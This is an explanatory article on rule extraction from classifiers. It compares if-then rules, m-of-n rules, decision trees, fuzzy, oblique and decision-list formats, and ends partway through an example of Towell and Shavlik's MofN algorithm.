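# Rule formats for explaining classifiers: if-then rules, m-of-n rules, decision trees and fuzzy rules compared

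## What is a rule format, and why must an explanation choose one?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, described by features, and assigns it to a class. A bank's model that sorts loan applications into "grant" and "refuse" is a classifier, and so is a hospital's model that takes a patient's symptoms and returns a diagnosis or none. Most classifiers are fitted to examples by a learning algorithm, and the result is often a neural network or a large ensemble of trees, with thousands or millions of numbers from which nobody can read the reasons for a decision. Rule extraction is an attempt to recover those reasons in readable form. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, a review of 132 extraction methods, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) define it as any algorithm that takes a trained model and produces symbolic knowledge reflecting the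 model's behaviour with high fidelity. The extracted rules must therefore work as a classifier themselves, so that anyone can apply them to a new input and expect the answer the model would have given.

A rule format is the notation in which an extraction algorithm writes its rules. Four formats are common in the literature. An if-then rule lists conditions and assigns a class when all of them hold. A condition is a test on a feature, such as "age over 60", that an input passes or fails. An m-of-n rule lists n conditions and assigns a class when at least m of them hold. A decision tree is a branching sequence of tests, and each input follows one path down to a leaf that names its class. A fuzzy rule has conditions that instead hold to a degree between 0 and 1. For example, a temperature of 38.4 °C can count as "high" to the degree 0.7.

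The designer of an extraction algorithm must choose the rule format before extraction begins, because the algorithm searches only among the rules that format allows. The same model can have a short explanation in one format and a long one in another.

### One diagnosis in four formats

Suppose a model has three yes-or-no features, fever, cough and fatigue, and returns a diagnosis exactly when at least two of them are present. There are eight possible combinations of symptoms, and four of them lead to the diagnosis. As if-then rules, the model reads:

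- If fever and cough, then diagnosis.
- If fever and fatigue, then diagnosis.
- If cough and fatigue, then diagnosis.

A patient who matches none of these rules gets no diagnosis. Two rules would not be enough. A patient with only fever and cough and a patient with only fever and fatigue differ on both cough and fatigue, so a rule that covers both patients could test only for fever. It would then wrongly cover a patient with fever alone. The same problem arises with any other two of the three two-symptom patients, so each needs a separate rule.

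The model can be written in one line as the m-of-n rule "if at least 2 of (fever, cough, fatigue), then diagnosis". This makes it explicit that any two of the symptoms are enough, which readers would have to work out for themselves from the three if-then rules.

A decision tree for the same model has five tests and six leaves:

```
fever?
├─ yes → cough?
│        ├─ yes → DIAGNOSIS
│        └─ no  → fatigue?
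│                 ├─ yes → DIAGNOSIS
│                 └─ no  → none
└─ no  → cough?
         ├─ yes → fatigue?
         │        ├─ yes → DIAGNOSIS
         │        └─ no  → none
         └─ no  → none
```

The fatigue test appears twice, on separate branches. The fever test comes first, although the model gives fever no more weight than the other two symptoms, and any of the three could have come first. A reader who assumed that the first test was the most important would be wrong about this model.

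A fuzzy version replaces the yes-or-no feature "fever" with the thermometer reading. A crisp rule, whose conditions are either true or false, needs a cut-off such as 38 °C, so it counts a patient at 38.1 °C as having a fever and one at 37.9 °C as not having one. The fuzzy rule is "if temperature is high and there is a cough, then diagnosis", together with a membership function, which gives the degree to which each reading counts as "high". If that degree rises evenly from 0 at 37 °C to 1 at 39 °C, a patient at 38.4 °C who coughs but feels no fatigue satisfies the first rule to degree 0.7 and the other two not at all. The diagnosis therefore holds to degree 0.7, and someone still has to decide whether that is enough to act on.

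If the cough is also a matter of degree, the word "and" needs a definition. The software described in Holena (2005), *Extraction of Fuzzy Logic Rules from Data by Means of Artificial Neural Networks*, lets users either multiply the degrees or add them and subtract 1, with a minimum of 0. If the temperature is high to degree 0.7 and the cough is present to degree 0.6, multiplying gives 0.42 and the other method gives 0.3, so two fuzzy rules with identical wording can describe different models.

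### Fidelity and accuracy

The three crisp versions above agree with the model on every patient. Extracted rules rarely do, because an exact set is often too long to read and the algorithm produces a shorter one that approximates the model. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the model give the same class. Accuracy, which can be measured for either the rules or the model, is the share of inputs given the correct class.

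The fidelity of a set of rules (how often they agree with the model) can differ from their accuracy (how often they are right). Suppose a two-class model is right about 90 patients in 100, and the rules agree with it on 95. The accuracy of the rules may then be anywhere from 85% to 95%. At 95% the rules classify better than the model, but only because the five patients on whom they disagree are all ones the model got wrong. The rules therefore leave out half of the model's mistakes, which are probably what the reader wanted to find. Accuracy matters to someone who plans to use the rules in place of the model, but fidelity comes first for someone who wants to know what the model does.

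A fidelity figure means little without the set of inputs used to measure it, and it can't help us choose between rules that score the same. In the diagnosis example, the rule "if fever and cough, then diagnosis" on its own agrees with the model on six of the eight combinations of symptoms. The simpler rule "if fever, then diagnosis" also agrees on six, but some of its errors are different, because it gives the diagnosis to people with fever alone. If all eight combinations are equally common, both rules have a fidelity of 75%. If most patients have either all three symptoms or none, both score close to 100%, although neither mentions fatigue.

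### Rules for a model and rules for a decision

The rules so far describe the whole model and are called global. A local explanation covers one decision. For a patient with fever and a cough but no fatigue, "fever and cough, therefore diagnosis" is a complete reason, but we can't tell from it what the model does with a patient who has a cough and fatigue.

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes the usual local procedure for explaining a single prediction. The algorithm generates inputs similar to the one being explained, records the classifier's answer to each, trains a small readable model on those answers and extracts rules from that model. One such method, LORE, generates the similar inputs with a genetic algorithm and fits a decision tree to them.

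El Mekkaoui and colleagues review 81 methods that produce crisp rules for feedforward networks, in which signals run one way from input to output. They classify 78 as global and 3 as local. The local count is probably too low, because the review classifies Anchors as global even though it produces a rule for one prediction at a time. Still, most methods in this literature are global. Many local explanations of neural networks use no rules and instead score each feature by its influence on the decision, which usually leaves out how the features combine.

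### The 1995 taxonomy

By the middle of the 1990s there were enough extraction methods for neural networks that the field needed a way to sort them. The scheme that stuck comes from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*. It has five dimensions:

- Expressive power is the kind of rule that the method produces, and so what its rules are able to say.
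- Translucency is how far the method looks inside the network. A pedagogical method uses only the network's answers, a decompositional one extracts rules for each unit and joins them together, and an eclectic one mixes the two approaches.
- Portability is the range of networks and training procedures with which the method works.
- Rule quality covers accuracy and fidelity, along with consistency (whether rules from different training runs make the same predictions) and comprehensibility.
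- Complexity is the computing effort that the method requires.

Holena calls expressive power the key aspect of the scheme and divides rules first by the truth values they can take. If-then rules and m-of-n rules are Boolean, meaning each is either true or false, so a method need only list the rules it found to be valid. A fuzzy rule can have any truth value from 0 to 1.

The dimensions are not independent. In 2005 every fuzzy extraction method that Holena knew of relied on a network built specially for the task, so choosing fuzzy rules meant giving up nearly all portability. Comprehensibility also depends on the format, which makes the usual measures of it unreliable. Researchers tend to count the rules and the conditions in each. By that count, the diagnosis takes either three rules with two conditions each or one rule with three conditions. The counts can't show whether readers find the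 single rule three times as easy to understand.

### Shape and content

"Expressive power" in the 1995 sense covers two things that Ciatto and colleagues separate. The first is the shape of the output, which may be a list of rules, a tree, or a table with a column for each case. The second is what each statement may contain. Propositional statements combine true-or-false conditions, including comparisons of one feature with a constant. M-of-n and fuzzy statements are described above. Oblique statements compare a weighted sum of features with a constant. For example, if "present" counts as 1 and "absent" as 0, the diagnosis can be written as the oblique statement "fever + cough + fatigue is at least 2".

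On this view, "decision tree" names a shape, "m-of-n" and "fuzzy" name kinds of content, and ordinary if-then rules are propositional content in the shape of a list or set. The formats can therefore be combined, and researchers have done so. Murphy and Pazzani's ID2-of-3 (1991) grows trees whose tests are m-of-n conditions, and Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN (1996) extracts such trees from trained networks. For the diagnosis, a tree with m-of-n tests needs one test and two leaves, while the ordinary tree needs five tests and six leaves.

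Of the 132 methods in the review's table, about 88 use only propositional statements. About 24 produce fuzzy rules, 8 produce m-of-n rules and 6 produce oblique rules. These counts overlap slightly because some methods combine types. By shape, at least 80 methods produce lists and at least 23 produce trees. Five of the eight m-of-n methods put their conditions into trees, but only one of the fuzzy methods clearly does something similar.

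Ciatto and colleagues suggest that propositional rules dominate because they are simple and because an algorithm can build them one feature at a time. These reasons concern the designer's convenience, and the counts should not be taken as evidence that propositional rules explain models best. The counts also include some ordinary learning algorithms, such as the tree learner that Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, because an algorithm that learns from data can equally well learn from a model's outputs. The reviewers found working software for only 27 of the 132 methods.

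Rule sets and decision trees were the preferred form of explanation for the shallow networks of the 1990s, and they remain dominant. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) found this in a review of 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that bring symbolic knowledge into deep learning, 79 of them on extraction.

### Expressivity and succinctness

Ciatto and colleagues list m-of-n rules as a separate level of "expressiveness", yet they point out that such a rule is only a concise way of writing an "or" over all combinations of m conditions. A 2-of-3 rule, for example, describes the same function as three if-then rules, one for each pair of conditions. Expressivity, meaning which functions a format can represent at all, is separate from succinctness, meaning how large a representation it needs for a given function.

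On yes-or-no features, sets of if-then rules and decision trees can both represent every function. A rule set can represent any function of n such features exactly by including one rule with n conditions for each combination of values to which the function assigns the class in question. A tree can do the same by testing all n features in a fixed order along every path and labelling each of the 2ⁿ leaves with the class that the function assigns there. Three features allow 256 different functions with two classes, and either format can represent all of them. Rule sets and trees built this way are too large to read for all but small models, since with 20 features the tree has 1,048,576 leaves. The two formats can therefore express the same things about such a model, but they differ in how much space they take and in how well people follow them.

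An example from Ciatto and colleagues shows that the same classifier can take up different amounts of space in different formats. Their classifier has three yes-or-no features, X, Y and Z, and three classes, A, B and C. A full table needs eight columns, one for each combination of features. Adding a symbol for "this feature does not matter here" reduces the table to four columns. A decision list, where the reader goes through if-then rules in order and uses the first that applies, needs two rules and a default: if Y, then A; otherwise, if X and Z, then C; otherwise B. With more features, the differences between formats can be much larger. A diagnosis that requires at least five of ten symptoms takes 252 if-then rules but only one m-of-n rule.

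The same proof applies to numerical features once somebody has fixed a list of tests, such as "temperature over 38 °C", because each test is itself a yes-or-no feature. But some models have boundaries that no finite list of such tests can reproduce. For example, one might flag a patient whenever systolic blood pressure exceeds diastolic by more than 60. A single oblique rule can express this exactly. Conditions that compare one feature with a constant can only divide the plane of possible readings into rectangles, so they approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. Adding rules makes the steps smaller but never removes them, so for this model the formats differ in expressivity.

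## What can a set of if-then rules say about a classifier?

A set of if-then rules for one class is a logical formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of "and"s. "And" joins the conditions inside each rule, and "or" joins the rules, since an input needs to satisfy only one of them to get the class. The three diagnosis rules form the DNF "(fever and cough) or (fever and fatigue) or (cough and fatigue)".

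A DNF with one rule for each combination of values that gets the class is always exact, but a shorter one often exists. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, use the example of a classifier that recognises common hollyhocks by four features: deciduous foliage, heart-shaped leaves, large flowers and a light green stem. Five of the 16 combinations count as hollyhocks, so five rules with four conditions each would do. Audemard and colleagues write the classifier as four rules with 14 conditions in total. It also fits into two rules with five:

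- If deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves, then hollyhock.
- If deciduous foliage, large flowers and a light green stem, then hollyhock.

All three versions agree with the classifier on every plant, but they give different impressions of it. One rule in the four-rule version requires deciduous foliage, heart-shaped leaves and flowers that are not large, yet flower size doesn't affect how the classifier labels any plant with that foliage and those leaves. The flower condition comes only from how the cases were split up, so even a rule set with perfect fidelity can contain conditions that make no difference to the classifier's output.

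### Sufficient conditions and the "otherwise"

Each rule in a DNF is a sufficient condition for the class. An input that fails one rule may still get the class by satisfying another. Inputs that fail every rule get the other class, but only by a convention that people often leave unwritten.

A medical example shows how much work the convention does. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, learned rules for chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients. Four rules and a default classify all 400 correctly:

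- If albumin is not 0, haemoglobin is below 14.9 and packed cell volume is below 48.3, then disease.
- If red blood cells are abnormal, haemoglobin is below 14.9 and packed cell volume is below 48.3, then disease.
- If the patient has diabetes, then disease.
- If red blood cells are abnormal, pus cells are normal, blood pressure is below 77.4, sodium is below 143 and packed cell volume is above 51.3, then disease.
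- Otherwise, no disease.

A positive diagnosis is easy to explain because one satisfied rule is enough. To explain a negative one, the reader has to find a failed condition in every rule. Here, albumin of 0, normal red blood cells and no diabetes are together enough for a negative diagnosis, but the list doesn't state that combination. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, note that such explanations can become complex when there are many rules.

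The diabetes rule is correct for these 400 records because every diabetic patient among them had kidney disease. Diabetes is not a sufficient condition in general, since many people with diabetes have healthy kidneys. Perreault and colleagues warn against taking perfect classification of so small a data set as proof that the rules are right.

With extracted rules, an input can match no rule and fall to the default either because the model assigns it the other class or because the extraction algorithm missed a region where the model assigns the first class. The reader can't tell which reason applies from the rules alone.

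### Rules for more than one class

One remedy is to write rules for both classes, which reveals the inputs that neither set covers. However, rules for different classes can then apply to the same input. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) call this negative overlap in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*. In their example, one rule assigns class 1 to blue inputs with a salary above 0, an age over 10, a weight over 80 and any size except 140. Another assigns class 0 when size is over 120 and weight is under 85. A blue input with a positive salary, age 30, size 130 and weight 82 satisfies both. A complete rule set therefore needs a default for inputs that no rule covers and a way to resolve conflicts between rules.

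Siala and colleagues check for both problems with a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that meet a list of logical conditions. The solver looks for an input that satisfies two rules with different classes, which is a conflict, or one that satisfies none of the rules, which is a gap. The user can add background knowledge, such as that an unemployed person can't have a salary above 50,000, so that the solver ignores impossible inputs. Without background knowledge, a person can check two rules for conflict by comparing them one feature at a time. Gaps are much harder to find by hand because they depend on all the rules at once.

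If no rules in the set conflict, a satisfied rule is enough to explain the decision. If some do, a tie-break may have selected a different rule, so the reader has to look at the others as well. Siala and colleagues found that well-known rule-learning tools produce sets with conflicts or redundant conditions. They also found conflicts among the rules from Anchors, so two of its explanations can cover the same input and give it different classes.

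Tie-breaking can also impose an order on the rules that the reader can't see. Yang and van Leeuwen give an example about flight delays. One rule gives a 72% chance of delay in winter snow, and another gives 35% for departures between 17:00 and 21:00 from a large hub. A flight that leaves a large hub at 18:30 on 20 December in snow satisfies both. If the software ranks rules by accuracy and the snow rule ranks higher, the evening rule means "35%, unless a higher-ranked rule also applies", but the printed rule omits that condition. Of the 15 earlier algorithms that Yang and van Leeuwen compare, six put their rules in an explicit order, four have a hidden ranking, two average the rules that apply, and three avoid conflicts by writing rules for one class only.

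Yang and van Leeuwen's own method does not rank the rules. It estimates the December flight's chance of delay from all flights that satisfy either rule, so both rules keep their printed meaning. The drawback is that the estimate includes evening flights in good weather. They prove that overlaps between rules with different probabilities make the model's predictions worse on average, so the learning algorithm favours rules with similar probabilities where they overlap.

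### Decision lists

A decision list puts the order in the open. Only the first rule that applies counts, and a final default catches everything else, so there are no gaps or conflicts. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced the format and described it as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come first. Audemard and colleagues write the hollyhock classifier as this list:

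- If deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves, then hollyhock.
- Otherwise, if no deciduous foliage, then not a hollyhock.
- Otherwise, if large flowers and a light green stem, then hollyhock.
- Otherwise, not a hollyhock.

The rule "if large flowers and a light green stem, then hollyhock" is correct in its place in the list because only plants with deciduous foliage reach it. On its own, it is false of this classifier, which rejects every plant without deciduous foliage. A reader who wants to quote the rule separately has to add the foliage condition. In a list of 50 rules, the last one may depend on the other 49 not applying.

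This dependence allows the individual rules to be shorter. Rivest studied k-decision lists, in which each rule has at most k conditions, and proved that they can represent more functions than three other formats with the same limit:

- DNFs whose rules have at most k conditions. To turn one into a list, write its rules in any order and add "otherwise, no".
- Conjunctive normal forms, which are "and"s of "or"s, with at most k conditions in each "or". The opposite of such a formula is a DNF with the same limit, and swapping "yes" and "no" throughout a list gives the opposite function.
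- Decision trees of depth k. Each path to a "yes" leaf is a rule with at most k conditions, so the tree is also a DNF within the limit.

Rule lists can express more than DNFs with the same number of conditions per rule. Suppose a doctor's policy is "if allergic, no drug; otherwise, if fever, drug; otherwise, if pain, drug; otherwise, no drug". Each rule in this list has one condition. An equivalent DNF needs two conditions per rule, as in "(no allergy and fever) or (no allergy and pain)".

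For longer rules, Rivest's proof of this strict advantage relied on a false claim. *Research Note on Decision Lists* (Kohavi and Benson, 1993) gives a counterexample and repairs the theorem by proving a stronger one. For any number n of features above two, there are decision lists with at most two conditions per rule for which every equivalent DNF has a rule that tests all n features. The paper's function for five features assigns "yes" when either the first feature is present or all the other four are, but not both. When the first feature is absent and the rest are present, the class is "yes", but changing any one feature makes it "no". A DNF rule that covers this input must therefore test all five features.

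A list can avoid this by dealing with the other cases first. It begins with "if the first feature is present and the second is absent, yes", then repeats this rule with the third, fourth and fifth features in place of the second. The next four rules are "if the second is absent, no" and the same for the third, fourth and fifth. Only inputs with features two to five all present are left, and "if the first is absent, yes; otherwise, no" settles them. But the list contains 13 conditions, the same number as the shortest DNF. The theorem is about the longest single rule and doesn't show that the whole explanation becomes shorter.

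Rivest was mainly interested in learning. For a fixed k, the number of conjunctions a rule can use grows only polynomially with the number of features, so an algorithm can try them all. It looks for a conjunction whose matching examples all have the same class, adds that rule to the list, removes those examples and repeats. If any k-decision list fits the examples, this procedure finds one. An extraction algorithm can run it on examples labelled by the model, but the list may be long and may be wrong about other inputs.

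### Numerical features and boxes

With numerical features, the rule "if temperature is between 38 and 40 and age is over 60, then diagnosis" covers a rectangle on a graph of temperature against age. Such a region is called a box, whatever the number of features. Its sides are parallel to the axes because each condition involves only one feature. A set of such rules covers a union of boxes.

We can calculate exactly the error that boxes make at a diagonal boundary like the one in the blood pressure example. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, range from 0 to 1, and the model answers "yes" when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. The "yes" region is the upper-right half of the unit square. Suppose also that every rule must be correct, so no box may cross the diagonal, and that inputs outside all the boxes get "no".

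A box that stays above the diagonal loses nothing by stretching to the top and right edges of the square. It loses nothing either if its lower-left corner moves down to the diagonal (a box that includes points exactly on the line gains no area, so they can be ignored). The best set of k boxes is therefore a staircase with k corners on the diagonal. Between the staircase and the diagonal lie k + 1 uncovered right-angled triangles. Each has two equal short sides, and the widths d₁, d₂, … of the triangles add up to 1. Their total area is

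(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ₊₁²) / 2.

For a fixed sum, the squares add up to the least when all the widths are equal. Each width is then 1/(k + 1), and the misclassified area is

(k + 1) × ½ × (1/(k + 1))² = 1/(2(k + 1)).

One rule misclassifies 25% of the square, and nine rules misclassify 5%. Reducing the error to 1% takes 49 rules, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 499. If the rules are allowed to be wrong at some points, the staircase can cross back and forth over the diagonal, and 25 rules, about half as many, bring the error below 1%. But a reader can then no longer assume that a rule is right whenever it applies. With three features, the boxes have to follow a sloping surface, so halving the error takes about four times as many of them.

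Each of the 49 rules gives a lower limit for x₁ and a lower limit for x₂, and the two limits always add up to 1. The rules are accurate, but a reader would have to compare many of them to notice this simple pattern.

### Oblique rules

The oblique rule "if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, then yes" expresses the same boundary exactly with one condition. Changing the weights on x₁ and x₂ can give the boundary any slope. Box rules are the special case in which each sum contains a single feature.

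The weights make the rule harder to use. Consider "if 0.4 × income − 0.7 × debt + 2 × years employed is greater than 15, then grant the loan", with income and debt in thousands. This rule has no fixed income threshold, because the income an applicant needs depends on their debt and years employed. The weights also depend on the units, so a large weight doesn't necessarily mean that the feature is important. To check whether the loan rule applies, an applicant has to know all three numbers and do the sum, whereas one failed condition is enough to show that a box rule doesn't apply.

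Perreault and colleagues compare their rules for the kidney data with those of an earlier method, the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which gives each rule a weight and adds up the weights of the rules that apply. An RRL model with 13 rules also classifies all 400 patients correctly. Diabetes adds about 0.3 in favour of disease in this model, and a serum creatinine of at most 1.27 counts 1.0 against. In the unweighted rules, diabetes is decisive on its own. The two models therefore classify every recorded patient the same way, but the effect of diabetes is very different in each. Weights show how much each risk factor counts, while plain rules show which factors are enough together.

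### Proving that a rule holds

An extraction algorithm that samples the model's answers can find a box in which every sampled input is a "yes". The model might still answer "no" somewhere between the samples. Thrun (1994), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, developed a way to prove that a box rule holds of a network at every point in the box. His method, validity interval analysis, assumes that the rule is false and looks for a contradiction:

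1. Give each input the interval that the rule allows.
2. Give the output the interval that would contradict the rule's conclusion.
3. Work forwards through the network. For each unit, calculate the lowest and highest values that the intervals before it permit, and cut its own interval down to that range.
4. Work backwards. For each earlier unit, cut away values that can't lead to the intervals after it. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints, gives the new limits.
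5. Repeat the forward and backward passes until an interval is empty or nothing changes. An empty interval means that no input in the box can contradict the rule, which proves it.

Suppose the diagonal model is a network that outputs the average of x₁ and x₂ and answers "yes" when the output is above 0.5. To test the rule "if x₁ is at least 0.6 and x₂ is at least 0.5, then yes", assume that the output is at most 0.5 somewhere in the box the rule covers. In the forward pass, the rule's lower bounds give an output of at least (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55. This contradicts the assumption, so the rule is proved for all of the infinitely many points in the box.

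If we lower the limit for x₂ to 0.3, the forward pass gives an output of at least 0.45, which leaves the interval from 0.45 to 0.5. The backward pass then narrows x₁ to between 0.6 and 0.7 and x₂ to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further passes change nothing. The rule remains unproved, and any counterexample must lie in that box. One counterexample is x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, which average 0.45.

In a network with hidden layers, the analysis can also stop without a contradiction when the rule is true, because it keeps a separate interval for each unit and does not record which values occur together. If one hidden unit is always high when another is low, the intervals may still allow both to be low at once. A proof from validity interval analysis is therefore reliable, but failing to find one does not show whether the rule is true.

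No method is likely to avoid this problem quickly in every case. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that checking whether a rule holds of a network of ReLU units is co-NP-complete. (A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and 0 otherwise.) This makes the check as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution, which no known algorithm does quickly in every case. The proof turns a formula into a network whose output reaches 1 somewhere in the unit cube only if the formula has a solution. The rule to be checked is simple: "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". Because all the difficulty is in the network, the result is the same for box rules, oblique rules and m-of-n rules, and a simpler format doesn't make the worst case easier to check.

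Thrun's method verified extracted box rules three decades before Wurm wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried to verify extracted rules. Thrun did not analyze how hard the problem is in general. Wurm also proves that if a finite set of rules of these kinds fits only one function that a ReLU network could compute, that function is constant. Rules can determine the class for every input, but they don't fully determine the numerical score behind it, which a bank might use to rank applicants.

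### A network built as a DNF

Another way to make sure the rules match the network is to build the network out of rules, as Perreault and colleagues do with their Neural Logic Networks. The hidden layer contains up to 128 "and" units, each of which is a rule, and an "or" unit for each class combines them, so the network is a DNF from the start.

Each connection from a condition to a rule has a weight between −1 and 1. A weight of 1 means the rule requires the condition, −1 means it requires the opposite, and 0 means the condition is irrelevant. During training the weights can take any value in between, so that gradient descent, the usual learning method for neural networks, can adjust them in small steps. The algorithm also resets rules that have stopped contributing. After training, it rounds the weights one at a time to −1, 0 or 1, choosing whichever allowed value gives the smaller error,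 and removes weights that don't help. The network learns its own cut-offs for numerical features. A single rule can also accept several values of a category, such as "red or blue", so the network's rule counts look lower than those of plain if-then rules.

This method tests whether learning can find the right DNF when one exists, but it can't explain a network that someone else has already trained. Perreault and colleagues measured classification by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

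The task was to predict whether X had won on each of 958 finished tic-tac-toe boards. The true answer is a DNF with eight rules of three conditions each, one for each row, column and diagonal. The Neural Logic Network scored 100 and found exactly those eight rules. RRL also scored 100, but with an average of 314 rules, including 75% of the true ones. An optimal decision diagram, a generalisation of a decision tree, scored 84 and found none of the eight. On the second MONK's problem, an artificial benchmark, the Neural Logic Network scored only 79 and found 53% of the true rules.

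In a preliminary test, one network with perfect accuracy on tic-tac-toe learned an alternative to the usual rule for each diagonal: if the diagonal has no O, X has won. This is correct for finished games. Every winning line for O crosses the diagonal, so O can't have won, and the game can't be a draw because a full board would have three Xs on the diagonal. On an empty board, however, the rule wrongly predicts a win for X. The alternative has the same fidelity as the usual eight rules on finished games, but only the usual rules describe what it means to win.

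Rules of this kind did much worse on the balance data, which describe a scale with a weight on each side. The four features are the two weights and their distances from the centre, each from 1 to 5, which makes 625 cases. The scale tips to the side where weight times distance is greater, and it balances when the products are equal. Although this relationship is easy to understand, the Neural Logic Network scored 58 with the features treated as numbers and 54 with them treated as categories, using an average of 94 and 72 rules respectively. RRL, which can weigh its rules against each other, scored 74 and 79, but needed 692 and 169 rules.

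The format used by Perreault and colleagues can express the balance rule without listing all 625 cases, although they say it can't. For example, the rule "if the left weight and left distance are both at least 4 and the right weight is at most 3, then left" covers 60 cases. It is always correct, since the left product is at least 16 and the right one at most 15. But changing any one feature of a balanced scale tips it, so no correct rule can cover two balanced cases, and each of the 49 balanced cases needs its own rule with four conditions.

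A single oblique condition can't separate the cases where the scale tips left from the rest, because the features are multiplied. A weight of 2 at distance 3 outweighs a weight of 1 at distance 5, so the condition would need a larger coefficient for weight than for distance. But a weight of 3 at distance 2 outweighs a weight of 5 at distance 1, so it would also need a larger coefficient for distance than for weight. Taking logarithms of the features turns the products into sums, which makes one oblique condition enough, but someone has to think of doing this before the extraction begins.

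## What does an m-of-n rule add?

An oblique rule can give every condition its own weight. An m-of-n rule is the special case in which all the weights are equal. If a condition counts as 1 when it holds and as 0 when it doesn't, the rule is

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≥ m.

An m-of-n rule is an "and" when m equals n, like an ordinary if-then rule, and an "or" when m is 1. The format adds the rules in between, which require more than one condition to hold but not all of them. Conditions can be negative, so "at least 2 of (fever, cough, no rash)" is also an m-of-n rule.

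The opposite of an m-of-n rule is another m-of-n rule of the same length. The rule fails when fewer than m of its n conditions hold, so at least n − m + 1 of them fail. For example, if a diagnosis requires at least five of ten symptoms, a patient gets no diagnosis when at least six are absent. A single m-of-n rule can therefore explain a negative answer as briefly as a positive one, which a set of if-then rules often can't do.

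The format also resembles a unit in a neural network. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and becomes active when the sum exceeds a threshold called the bias. An m-of-n rule is a unit whose weights are all 1 and whose bias lies between m − 1 and m.

### Interchangeable conditions

Equal weights make the conditions interchangeable. Any m of them are enough, and exchanging one for another never changes the answer.

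Many classifiers don't give their features equal weight, as an m-of-n rule does. Suppose a model answers "yes" when x₁ holds, or when both x₂ and x₃ hold. An m-of-n rule would have to list all three features, because each can affect the answer. If it lists each feature once, it can't match the model, because x₁ alone gives "yes" and x₂ alone gives "no". An oblique rule can match it, with a weight of 2 for x₁, a weight of 1 for each of the others and a threshold of 2. Listing a condition twice has the same effect as doubling its weight, so "at least 2 of (x₁, x₁, x₂, x₃)" also matches the model exactly.

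An extraction algorithm that lists each feature only once might return "at least 2 of (x₁, x₂, x₃)" for this model. The rule is wrong only when x₁ holds alone, so its fidelity is 87.5% if all eight inputs are equally common. But a reader would wrongly conclude that x₁ is not sufficient on its own.

M-of-n rules soon become hard to read when they repeat conditions. A single m-of-n rule can express the hollyhock classifier by requiring at least five of seven entries: deciduous foliage (listed three times), heart-shaped leaves (twice), large flowers (once) and a light green stem (once). The two if-then rules are much clearer.

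A single m-of-n rule that lists each feature at most once can represent 54 of the 256 functions of three yes-or-no features. Allowing unequal weights adds 48 more, all of the form "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃" or "x₁, and at least one of x₂ and x₃", possibly with features swapped or negated. No single weighted sum can represent "exactly one of x₁ and x₂", because each feature alone would have to bring the sum up to the threshold, so both together would exceed it, although the answer for both is "no". A set of m-of-n rules can represent every function, because it can include ordinary if-then rules.

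### From if-then rules to m-of-n rules

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, arrived at the m-of-n format by noticing a pattern in extracted if-then rules. Their networks came from KBANN, a program that turns if-then rules written by experts into a network. It puts heavy weights on the links that correspond to conditions and light weights on all other links. Training on examples then corrects the network, and extraction turns it back into rules.

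The extraction assumes that every unit is almost fully on or almost fully off, so that its behaviour amounts to a yes-or-no rule. It also assumes that training leaves the meaning of each unit roughly unchanged, so the extracted rules can reuse the experts' names for intermediate conclusions.

The older approach, which Towell and Shavlik call SUBSET, looks for sets of incoming links that are enough to activate a unit whatever the other links carry. Each set becomes an if-then rule. In one of their examples, a unit A has links of equal weight from B, C and D, and a link with the opposite weight from E. Suppose the weights are 1 and −1 and the bias is 1.5. B and C then activate A if E is off, since 1 + 1 is 2. B, C and D together activate it even if E is on, since 3 − 1 is also 2. After removing a redundant rule, SUBSET returns four:

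- If B, C and D, then A.
- If B, C and not E, then A.
- If B, D and not E, then A.
- If C, D and not E, then A.

Towell and Shavlik saw that "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E}, then A" replaces four if-then rules, one for each combination of three conditions. The single rule also makes it clear that the absence of E counts as much as the presence of B.

SUBSET also has a practical problem, because the number of possible sets doubles with every link. In 1988 Saito and Nakano limited a similar search to rules with four conditions, and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik instead limited the number of sets that SUBSET could keep for each unit, so its rules only approximate the network. A closer match would take many more rules.

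### The MofN algorithm

Towell and Shavlik's own algorithm, MofN, looks for groups of interchangeable links directly. It has six steps:

1. Group the links into each unit by weight. Every link starts as its own group, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest groups until none are closer than 0.25.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that make no difference. Some can't affect whether the sum exceeds the bias in any situation. Others could in principle, but no training example needs them.
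4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases, because the earlier steps may have changed when each unit becomes active.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of conditions with a threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the weighted rule with rules that have no weights.

Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* gives a simple example. A unit with a bias of 10.9 has seven incoming links: three with an average weight of 6.1 and four with an average weight of 1.1. One heavy link and all four light ones add up to only 10.5, while two heavy links add up to 12.2. The light links never change whether the total exceeds the bias, so the algorithm removes them and returns "at least 2 of (A, C, F)".

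Removing the weights takes more work when two groups matter. In another example, A holds when

5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10.

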